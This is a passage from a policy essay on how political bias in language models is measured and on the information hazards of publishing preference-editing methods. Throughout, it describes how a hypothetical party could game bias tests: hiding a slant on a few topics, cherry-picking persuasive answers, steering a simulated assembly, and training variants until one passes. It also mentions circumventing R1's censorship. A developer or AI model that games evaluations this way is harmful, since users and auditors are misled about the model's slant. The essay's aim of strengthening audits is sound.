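Basing the midpoint on opinion polls would make it harder to rig, but polls also record the effects of propaganda. In a country where the state controls the press, a developer who trains a model to match even a flawless survey could install much of the government's account. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* reports that the developers of OpinionQA, a dataset for comparing models' answers with US polls, warn against using it as a training target.

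A model could score in the middle of a single left-right scale and still give one-sided answers about labour unions or the death penalty. In Stray and colleagues' data, Americans' views on these two issues had little to do with where they stood on that scale.

### Equal treatment of mirrored requests

Developers have put more work into a test that needs no midpoint. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics in US politics. The requests in each pair take opposing sides but ask for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay or a funny story. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, and separately whether each one acknowledges counterarguments or refuses the request.

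In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader chooses between three options: (A) the first answer is better, (B) the second is better, or (C) they are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives C a probability of at least 0.5, and the model's score is the percentage of pairs that are even-handed.

In a hypothetical example, a model writes three detailed paragraphs in response to "Argue that a carbon tax would help the economy" and a few bullet points in response to "Argue that a carbon tax would hurt the economy".

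| | A (first better) | B (second better) | C (similar) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.38 | Not even-handed |
| After the second answer improves | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 | Even-handed |

The second row passes even though the grader still rates the first answer more than twice as likely to be better. The final percentage also doesn't show the direction of the bias, so a model that favours the left in 6% of pairs gets the same 94% as one that favours each side in 3%.

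The party can easily pass this test by training the chatbot to treat both sides equally on 141 topics and to favour the party on the other nine, including the carbon tax. With nine requests per topic, the chatbot fails 81 of the 1,350 pairs and scores 94%, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025. Publishing the number of A and B verdicts for each topic would reveal the bias.

The grader adds some uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of a sample of pairs, more than the 85% that Anthropic found between human graders in a similar test. But most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.55. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what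 the user had asked. The graders' results differed most for Meta's Llama 4, which had the lowest score in the main test, 66%.

Phan and colleagues later ran newer models on Anthropic's requests and on their own test, which pairs subjects such as socialism and capitalism. The test scores "sentiment consistency", or whether the model frames the two subjects alike, and "helpfulness consistency", or how fully it answers. It uses both scores because a model could do well on either one without being even-handed. A model that hedges every answer will have a consistent tone but help nobody, while a model that writes whatever propaganda the user requests will help both sides but be manipulative each time.

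| Developer | Anthropic's test, 2025 | Anthropic's requests, 2026 | Sentiment consistency, 2026 | Helpfulness consistency, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 53% (Grok 4.3) | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 90% (GPT-5.5) | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Grok's fall may partly reflect different settings, since Anthropic had tested Grok 4 with its maker's system prompt. The gap between tests is more informative. GPT-5.5 looks nearly even-handed when a grader compares how helpful its answers are but strongly inconsistent when a grader looks for differences in framing, so a company could truthfully advertise either result.

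Someone also has to decide which subjects are comparable. When Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, but when they asked it to attack Islam, it declined a "blanket attack" and offered criticism of particular laws and movements. The researchers count this difference as bias. A developer could reply that Muslims are a small minority in the United States and that the two requests carry different risks. The test can't settle that disagreement, because whoever wrote the pair assumed that the two cases were alike.

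Equal treatment is more convincing when almost everyone accepts the comparison. Before training, the Qwen model that Phan and colleagues used valued the lives of every non-white group less than those of white people. Training for consistency brought its valuations of all the groups closer to equality, and it is hard to see which legitimate interest that harmed.

A published test can also become a training target. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes 3,240 new pairs of requests, based on Anthropic's categories and tasks, for training a model to be more even-handed. This is a reasonable way to fix a bias, but a high score on Anthropic's test would then partly reflect training on similar requests.

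### Scoring one answer at a time

Most users ask only one side of a question, so a mirrored test can miss a slant in ordinary answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of single answers. It covers 100 topics with about 500 questions, five per topic, which range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, on five faults:

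- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI's older models did worst, with scores of up to 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was greatest when the question was emotionally charged, and emotionally charged liberal wording had more effect than the conservative equivalent.

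OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 200 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 2% of the political ones.

The party could pass this test if it controlled the standard. OpenAI wrote its own examples of objective answers and used them to develop the grading instructions and check the grader. If the party wrote the examples instead, an "objective" answer about the carbon tax could begin with job losses every time.

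Even carefully written instructions may matter less than the choice of grader. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had language models judge the neutrality of encyclopedia articles using an eight-part definition. It then repeated some of the assessments without the definition, and 93.8% of those kept the same direction. The judgments evidently reflected a notion of neutrality learned in training more than the written one. The written definition gives viewpoints weight in proportion to their significance, whereas Anthropic's approach is to treat them equally.

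### Acceptance by people on several sides

Researchers can ask the public to rate slant instead of relying on a grader. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings that 10,007 Americans gave to answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans. According to Stanford's business school, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

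These ratings are good evidence of how people perceive the answers, but a perceived slant is not always a fault. If the evidence on a question favours one party, an accurate answer will look partisan to the other.

Stray and colleagues define neutrality by approval from both sides rather than by an absence of slant. They call an answer neutral if it meets two conditions. First, no other available answer would raise one side's average approval without lowering the other's. Second, among the answers that meet the first condition, it has the smallest approval gap, |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

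They tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed issues, using questions adapted from Reddit posts. The table gives average approval for some of the answers.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
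| GPT-5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The gap in approval between the two sides is equally small for Grok's default answers and the two-paragraph answers, but both sides liked the two-paragraph answers more, so Grok's fail the first condition. A refusal would probably fail it for the same reason. The two-paragraph answer was the most neutral on 60% of the issues. Its approval was less than 10% below that of answers that took people's own side, although on abortion conservatives' approval fell by 26%. One participant rejected the idea that school vouchers have two sides.

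This is the hardest of the tests for the party to pass, because supporters of the carbon tax would give a weak version of their case a low rating. But both sides can approve of an answer that still sways readers toward one of them. The party could write twenty two-sided answers, discard those that either side dislikes, and keep the one that turns the most readers against the tax. This would be most likely to work on technical questions, where supporters may not know their own side's best arguments. Participants also read only one answer per issue, so they couldn't notice a pattern visible only across many answers.

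A change in readers' opinions wouldn't prove that the party had cheated. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* argues that persuasion by the better argument may be legitimate, but persuasion that depends on leaving out key information is not. To tell which had happened, someone would again have to judge which information was key.

### The verdict of a citizens' assembly

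Mazeika and colleagues chose an assembly as their target because random selection gives every kind of citizen a chance to take part, and deliberation can produce agreement on questions that divide the public. Phan and colleagues also suggest an assembly as an alternative to the midpoint. An assembly has an advantage over the other tests because its authority comes from a procedure people might accept even when they dislike the result.

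That argument applies to a real assembly. No member of the public took part in the simulated one or could object to it, and whoever wrote its prompts could change the result. Suppose six simulated citizens are each equally likely to support or oppose the tax. A majority then supports it 34% of the time and opposes it equally often. If the party rewords the prompt so that each citizen has a 60% chance of opposing the tax, a majority opposes it 54% of the time and supports it 18% of the time. The party could still accurately describe its target as the votes of citizens drawn from census data.

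A real assembly would be harder to manipulate, but somebody has to choose its questions, its expert witnesses and the population it represents. The party could arrange a fair lottery and then give the members a reading list about energy bills. Independent organisers and published materials would guard against this, but they wouldn't settle which population the assembly should represent. A group of Americans could deliberate perfectly and still have no authority over the answers a chatbot gives in Kenya.

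### Approximate neutrality and the range of acceptable views

These difficulties might mean that researchers need better tests, or that there is no neutral position for a test to detect. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that there is none. In their view, neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some political movements reject. The centre is also a political position, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because an observer can't foresee all of an answer's consequences or know its maker's true intentions. The obstacles are also technical, since people choose the training data and a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer by chance.

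They conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, since a model can be more or less neutral even if none is perfectly neutral. They describe eight ways to do it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, reflect each user's own politics, or disclose its general lean. Many models with different biases can also balance each other. Each option has a drawback. For example, refusing can keep people from learning their rights, and presenting many views can make a weak one look respectable.

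This is a sensible response to the impossibility argument, because degrees of bias are often easy to compare. People can tell that a chatbot which denies a massacre is more biased than one that mentions petrol prices first, even without a definition of perfect neutrality.

But an approximation still needs someone to decide which views are "reasonable". Fisher and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls and note that he deliberately left the word vague. In their own experiment, they decided that models should answer questions about universal rights directly, without presenting several views, and took the rights from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views in 68.8% of its answers to these questions, and they therefore treated those answers as excessively cautious. Yet the Declaration includes rights to medical care and to seek asylum,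 and American politicians disagree about how far the government should guarantee either. Fisher and colleagues call their choices subjective.

The party could make better use of this freedom than of any other. It could decide that the reasonable views are to abolish the carbon tax now, phase it out over ten years, or freeze it, and class an increase as a fringe idea. The chatbot would then present the three views with perfect balance. China's standard has a similar effect when it lets a model discuss the political system but not question one-party rule.

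Experts can make the range more defensible by writing it down. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a flowchart developed with experts that applies different rules to factual questions, loaded questions and questions about what someone should do. Each rule comes with examples of answers that pass and fail. The flowchart's developers don't claim that their definitions are the only ones or the best, but outsiders can at least dispute a particular rule.

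### Openness about the target

If a developer has to choose a target for a model's values, it can disclose that target. Disclosure treats users as adults who can allow for a known bias, as they do with a party newspaper. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings and their likely sources. Disclosure also helps with the other tests, because outsiders who know the target can check how the developer produced it.

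The party passes the test as soon as it publishes a charter that opposes the carbon tax. Whether the test has failed depends on why installing values is wrong. If it is wrong because it deceives users, an openly partisan chatbot is as legitimate as a campaign leaflet. But if the problem is using a dominant product to move public opinion, a published charter changes little, especially if users have no real alternative. China's government, for example, publishes the values that chatbots must uphold, but its citizens still can't choose a legal chatbot that rejects them. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by the political scientist Andrew Hall, describes two possible outcomes, one in which models with different informed views compete in a healthy way and another in which a few billionaires control what people read.

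Readers learn less from a vaguely worded charter than from the thousands of answers the party used for training. Disclosure is also needed when other companies build products on the model. Anthropic has published its test and some of the character traits it trains into Claude, including one about not seeming liberal or conservative. But businesses that build on Claude through its programming interface may configure it to reflect their own values, so their customers would need a separate disclosure.

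## Does publishing these methods make ideological use cheaper?

Published methods for measuring and retraining preferences help outsiders check any model, while a developer's disclosure of the preferences it trains toward helps them check only one. The methods also help anyone who wants to train a model toward preferences of their own choosing. Mazeika and colleagues put their code and data online, so a political party can download the same tools as an auditor.

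### The marginal cost argument

The case against publishing these methods depends on how much publication lowers the cost of an edit, not on the total cost. If a ministry's engineers already know everything in a paper, publishing it doesn't help them, however harmful their model is.

For each actor, let H₀ be the expected harm if researchers keep a method to themselves, and H₁ the expected harm if they publish it and nobody's defences improve. Let D be the harm that auditors and other defenders prevent only because of the publication. Publishing makes ideological misuse worse if

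Σ(H₁ − H₀) > D

where Σ adds up the differences for all actors. A lower cost can raise H₁ in two ways. Someone who couldn't afford an edit may now go ahead, or someone who would have made one anyway may make a better one for the same money. If neither happens, the ministry has saved some money and the public is no worse off.

### Hazards, attackers and defenders

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Some hazards come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. In preference editing, the nearest equivalent is a finished partisan training set or a retrained model. Other hazards come from a general idea, because a capable reader can work out the details. Even showing that something is possible can encourage imitation.

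Bostrom also warned that drawing attention to a known idea can be hazardous. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and a public warning may point to the best one. Critics of alignment research can create this hazard too. Ball and Hackemann published a table comparing methods of control by cost, required access and depth, which a censor could find useful. But suppression can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

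*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have acquired the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply a discovery but not make it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A new insight helps strong laboratories, code helps weaker ones, and trained weights help people who can't afford the training.

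How well defenders can respond to a published flaw depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often closer to the lock case because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop relying on voices to recognise each other. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, though they don't count its other benefits, such as scientific progress.

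Value installation falls somewhere between the two examples, because engineers can retrain a slanted model, but nobody can quickly change people's habit of trusting a fluent answer.

### What happened with GPT-2

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and abusive posts. To slow misuse, it released the smallest of four versions first and the largest nine months later. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the meantime four research organisations studied misuse, detection and bias, and that in May OpenAI published samples of the model's output so that others could build detectors.

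OpenAI divided potential misusers into unskilled people with few resources, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. It monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse but very little sign that anyone was preparing to act on it. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to media coverage of the first release, so OpenAI's caution may have caused some of the interest. The company could not see what states did in private, although it knew that several governments had experimented with language models. It concluded that staged release mainly affects people with low or moderate skills.

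Even for them, the delay was hard to maintain. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that others could do so. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers.

The precedent is only partly relevant to preference editing. OpenAI was withholding weights that were expensive to produce, so it had some control over when others could use a similar model. A method for retraining a model takes a page or two to describe, and suitable open-weight models are already available.

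### Three actors and some assumed costs

The table compares a state with capable laboratories, a company whose government requires certain political answers, and a small party with an open-weight model. All the figures are invented. They cover the staff and computing costs of an edit that carries over to questions nobody listed and does little other damage. Individuals have trained partisan models for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, but to a lower standard.

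| Actor | Cost before publication | Cost after publication | Saving | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with capable laboratories | $500,000 | $480,000 | 4% | None, since it would pay either price |
| Developer under a mandate | $2,000,000 | $1,400,000 | 30% | None, since it needs approval to operate |
| Small party with a budget of $30,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | 67% | The party can now afford the edit |

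Publishing the method saves the state little because its engineers already know most of it. China had relevant projects before *Utility Engineering* appeared in February 2025. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that the People's Daily was building a "mainstream values corpus" for training, and that in May 2024 the internet regulator revealed plans for a chatbot based partly on Xi Jinping's political philosophy.

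Suppose the developer needs ten rounds of retraining and testing at $200,000 each, and better methods reduce this to seven. The party hires a specialist for $5,000 a week and spends another $5,000 on computing. Published code and instructions cut the specialist's work from eleven weeks to three.

Only the party changes its decision, but the developer may matter more. Suppose the party's chatbot attracts 100,000 users and the developer's has 50 million. If published auditing methods help 1% of the developer's users recognise the slant or switch to another model, 500,000 people benefit, five times as many as the party reaches. If the developer instead uses the published methods to make its slant more persuasive, the harm could easily exceed the harm the party does. A hundred such parties would reach 10 million people, so the number of small actors matters too. Ball and Hackemann focus on governments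 and large providers because people who fine-tune other companies' models usually have less money and a smaller audience.

### Why publication may change little

The published edit is ordinary fine-tuning on answers from an unusual source. Mazeika and colleagues call it a "simple" baseline and a proof of concept. It uses a standard loss function, and an engineer who has fine-tuned a chatbot could probably reproduce it from a short description. David Rozado had trained a right-leaning model two years earlier without measuring any utilities.

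DeepSeek also did not need *Utility Engineering* to give R1 its stock answers about Taiwan. It released the model in January 2025, a month before the paper came out.

China has also published instructions. In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a standard suggesting that developers keep a bank of questions likely to produce risky output, use it to optimise the model, and then retest the model. The standard also lists "safety fine-tuning" on annotated examples, and recommends instruction tuning and reinforcement learning to fix problems found after launch. At least one reviewer must approve every safety example, while ordinary training examples need only spot checks. Two companion standards cover annotation and training data in more detail. The Chinese authorities have arguably given companies more practical advice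 on organising political retraining than alignment researchers have.

Researchers can use this argument to excuse too much, however, because any of them can point out that earlier papers contained most of the idea or that a rival would soon have published it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that defence and suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. They also recommend judging a line of research by what it is likely to lead to. For example, critics of OpenAI's caution had objected that GPT-2's text was too hard to direct for a disinformation campaign, but that soon began to change with later models.

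By that standard, alignment research has probably made ideological training much cheaper. Direct preference optimisation and low-rank adaptation, for example, both cut the cost of retraining. They also made useful chatbots cheaper to build, so withholding them to hinder propagandists would have sacrificed a large benefit. Both methods are now so widely known that withholding the next paper on utilities would not stop anyone from using them.

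### Why it may still change something

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that nobody can direct is hard to use for any purpose. They note that the developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". The argument concerns future AI that surpasses humans at almost every intellectual task, though they think a milder trade-off between misalignment and misuse might exist today.

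For current chatbots, the greater danger is probably that better methods will make a slant harder to notice. Crude edits have noticeable side effects. The free-market model that Graham and colleagues trained also expressed extreme views about groups of people, and R1 skipped its usual reasoning on sensitive subjects. Researchers study such side effects to prevent them, but a party might use a remedy like OpenAI's brief retraining to remove a model's extremism while keeping its free-market views.

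Better methods could also make a stance harder to remove. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see less direct risk in robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when users try to manipulate it, because such research does not determine what that behaviour is. This is less reassuring for value installation, because a ministry that has chosen an official line wants the model to keep to it. A good defence would have closed loopholes like the one Naseh and colleagues used to get answers from R1 on censored subjects. Ball and Hackemann describe the view that these loopholes are a kind of "freedom insurance", much like the VPNs people use to get around national firewalls.

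The saving for a developer under a mandate is less certain. Some Chinese companies have complied through slow trial and error, and they would find out sooner what each round of training had changed if they measured thousands of preferences before and after it. But the company in Hangzhou could not have learned from any alignment paper what its regulator wanted, so the 30% saving in the table may be too high.

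A published measure of values could also give a regulator a new test to impose. For example, a ministry could use a method like utility analysis and require a model to choose unification with Taiwan over independence in at least 95% of paired comparisons. This would test whether the model agrees with the official position. China's current standard does not, so a model can avoid expressing agreement. The test would also take little computation, since the original measurement of 500 outcomes took only about 179,000 one-letter replies.

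American officials could use the same method to measure "unsolicited ideological content". This would make the rule clearer for vendors, but whoever chose which outcomes to compare would largely decide what counted as ideology. Neither the Chinese standard nor the US guidance contains a test of this kind. The results would also depend on wording, as they did when GPT-4o compared American and Japanese lives.

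### What defenders gain

Auditors often gain more from publication than the strongest attackers do. A state laboratory could develop its own way to measure a model's preferences, but a newspaper, a small university group or a company choosing a model for its customers often could not, though it could use a published method. Much of the evidence about censorship in Chinese models comes from outside researchers who used public weights and standard methods. Perplexity also relied on these to retrain R1.

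Public tests also help people who want to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that researchers built to write and detect fake news. When the researchers used the detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect. A party could likewise train twenty versions of a chatbot, run a public bias test on each, and release the most persuasive version that passes.

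A remedy also has to reach the people affected. Perplexity's version of R1 helps only those who choose to use it. It can't change the copies of R1 that other people have downloaded or the answers on DeepSeek's own website, and no company could legally offer it as a public chatbot in mainland China. Publication therefore protects people best where they can choose between models. In a country that allows only approved models, an audit can inform foreigners and people with VPNs, but most users will keep getting the same answers.

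On balance, publishing measurement methods seems worth the risk, because strong attackers need them least and outside auditors have few substitutes. The case for publishing is weaker for methods that mainly make an edit harder to detect or undo, because defenders may have no good response.

### Between full release and secrecy

Researchers can release some parts of their work and withhold others. The table gives a rough assessment for preference editing.

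| What researchers withhold | Whom this slows | What defenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| The finding that a method works | Hardly anyone, since fine-tuning is well known | A warning about what to look for |
| Training code | Small groups, perhaps by days or weeks | An easy way to check the experiment |
| A partisan training set | Small groups that would have to write their own | Material for studying how a slant arises |
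| The weights of a partisan model | People who cannot train models | A known example on which to try out detectors |
| Some of the questions in an audit | Anyone training a model to pass it | The chance to criticise those questions |

Withholding the weights of a partisan model seems easiest to defend. Researchers can still give the weights to auditors on request, and the public can learn most of what matters from the paper. OpenAI's contracts with its GPT-2 partners are one example of such restricted sharing. They barred partners from passing the model on and required them to submit manuscripts for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

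These contracts give a developer power over the people who examine its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it after an unflattering report. Such a board would be especially useful for political audits, because a company could otherwise favour reviewers who share its politics.

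Limited release also depends on preventing leaks. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Companies can't contest audit questions that are kept secret, a problem raised in objections to the US government's plan for secret benchmarks. An auditor could publish each set of questions after using it and write new ones for the next audit. Companies could then dispute unfair questions, though only after the result, and couldn't train on the next set in advance.

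A smaller reform would be to take impact statements more seriously. Ball and Hackemann cite an analysis of statements from NeurIPS in 2020, which found that most were superficial and stressed benefits over harms. The 2026 guidelines for ICML, another large machine learning conference, still provide a stock sentence for papers whose ethical issues are well established. A useful statement for a paper on preference editing would name the actors who could not have made the edit before and explain how an auditor could detect it.

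### Evidence that would change the estimate

A controlled experiment could directly measure how much published methods help. Two groups of engineers with similar skills would get the same open-weight model, budget and political target, but only one group would have access to recent papers on preference editing. A third group would then try to identify the edited models and undo the changes. If the papers saved little time and made the edits no harder to detect, the case for restricting them would be weak. The case would be stronger if they saved a lot of time or, especially, made the edits much harder to detect.

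There would be evidence that publication had made a difference outside the laboratory if a regulator adopted a published preference test, or if a developer's internal documents showed that it had used utility control to meet a political requirement. The absence of such evidence is only mildly reassuring, because companies seldom explain how they train models to answer political questions.

The estimate also depends on how far AI agents can replace the specialist the party would otherwise hire. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can carry out post-training by themselves. Each agent gets a small base model, one high-end graphics processor and ten hours, with no starter code or human help, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page. In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained. In *ImportAI 449*,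 an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted that agents had improved quickly, from 9.9% about six months earlier. He expected that within two years an AI system would be able to find an open-weight model and improve it for a given objective unaided.

By November, the gap was much smaller for at least one model. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol raised the base version of Qwen3 4B from a score of 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. The agent's version was better than the official one at calling software tools (93.5% to 84.0%) but much worse on ArenaHard, a test of answers to open-ended requests (13.6% to 49.2%).

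That weakness may matter for a chatbot that has to argue a political case. But a party's task would be easier than the benchmark's, because the party could start with a model that already converses well and change only its politics. Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1 with just 200 examples. An agent could write such examples, train the model and have another language model score the results. But the benchmark does not test political edits or whether a commercial agent would agree to make one.

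If an agent cuts the specialist's work in the earlier illustration to one week, or half a week with the published methods, the edit costs the party $10,000 or $7,500 respectively. The party can afford either, so publication no longer affects its decision, although the overall risk from small parties has grown.

Agents may still depend on what people publish. *AutoTrainess* (2026) turned human experience of post-training into written skills for agents to follow, and agents with these skills outperformed agents without them on the benchmark. A detailed paper on preference editing could help an agent in the same way. Repeating the controlled experiment with agents instead of engineers would show how much such a paper helps them, and would cost far less.
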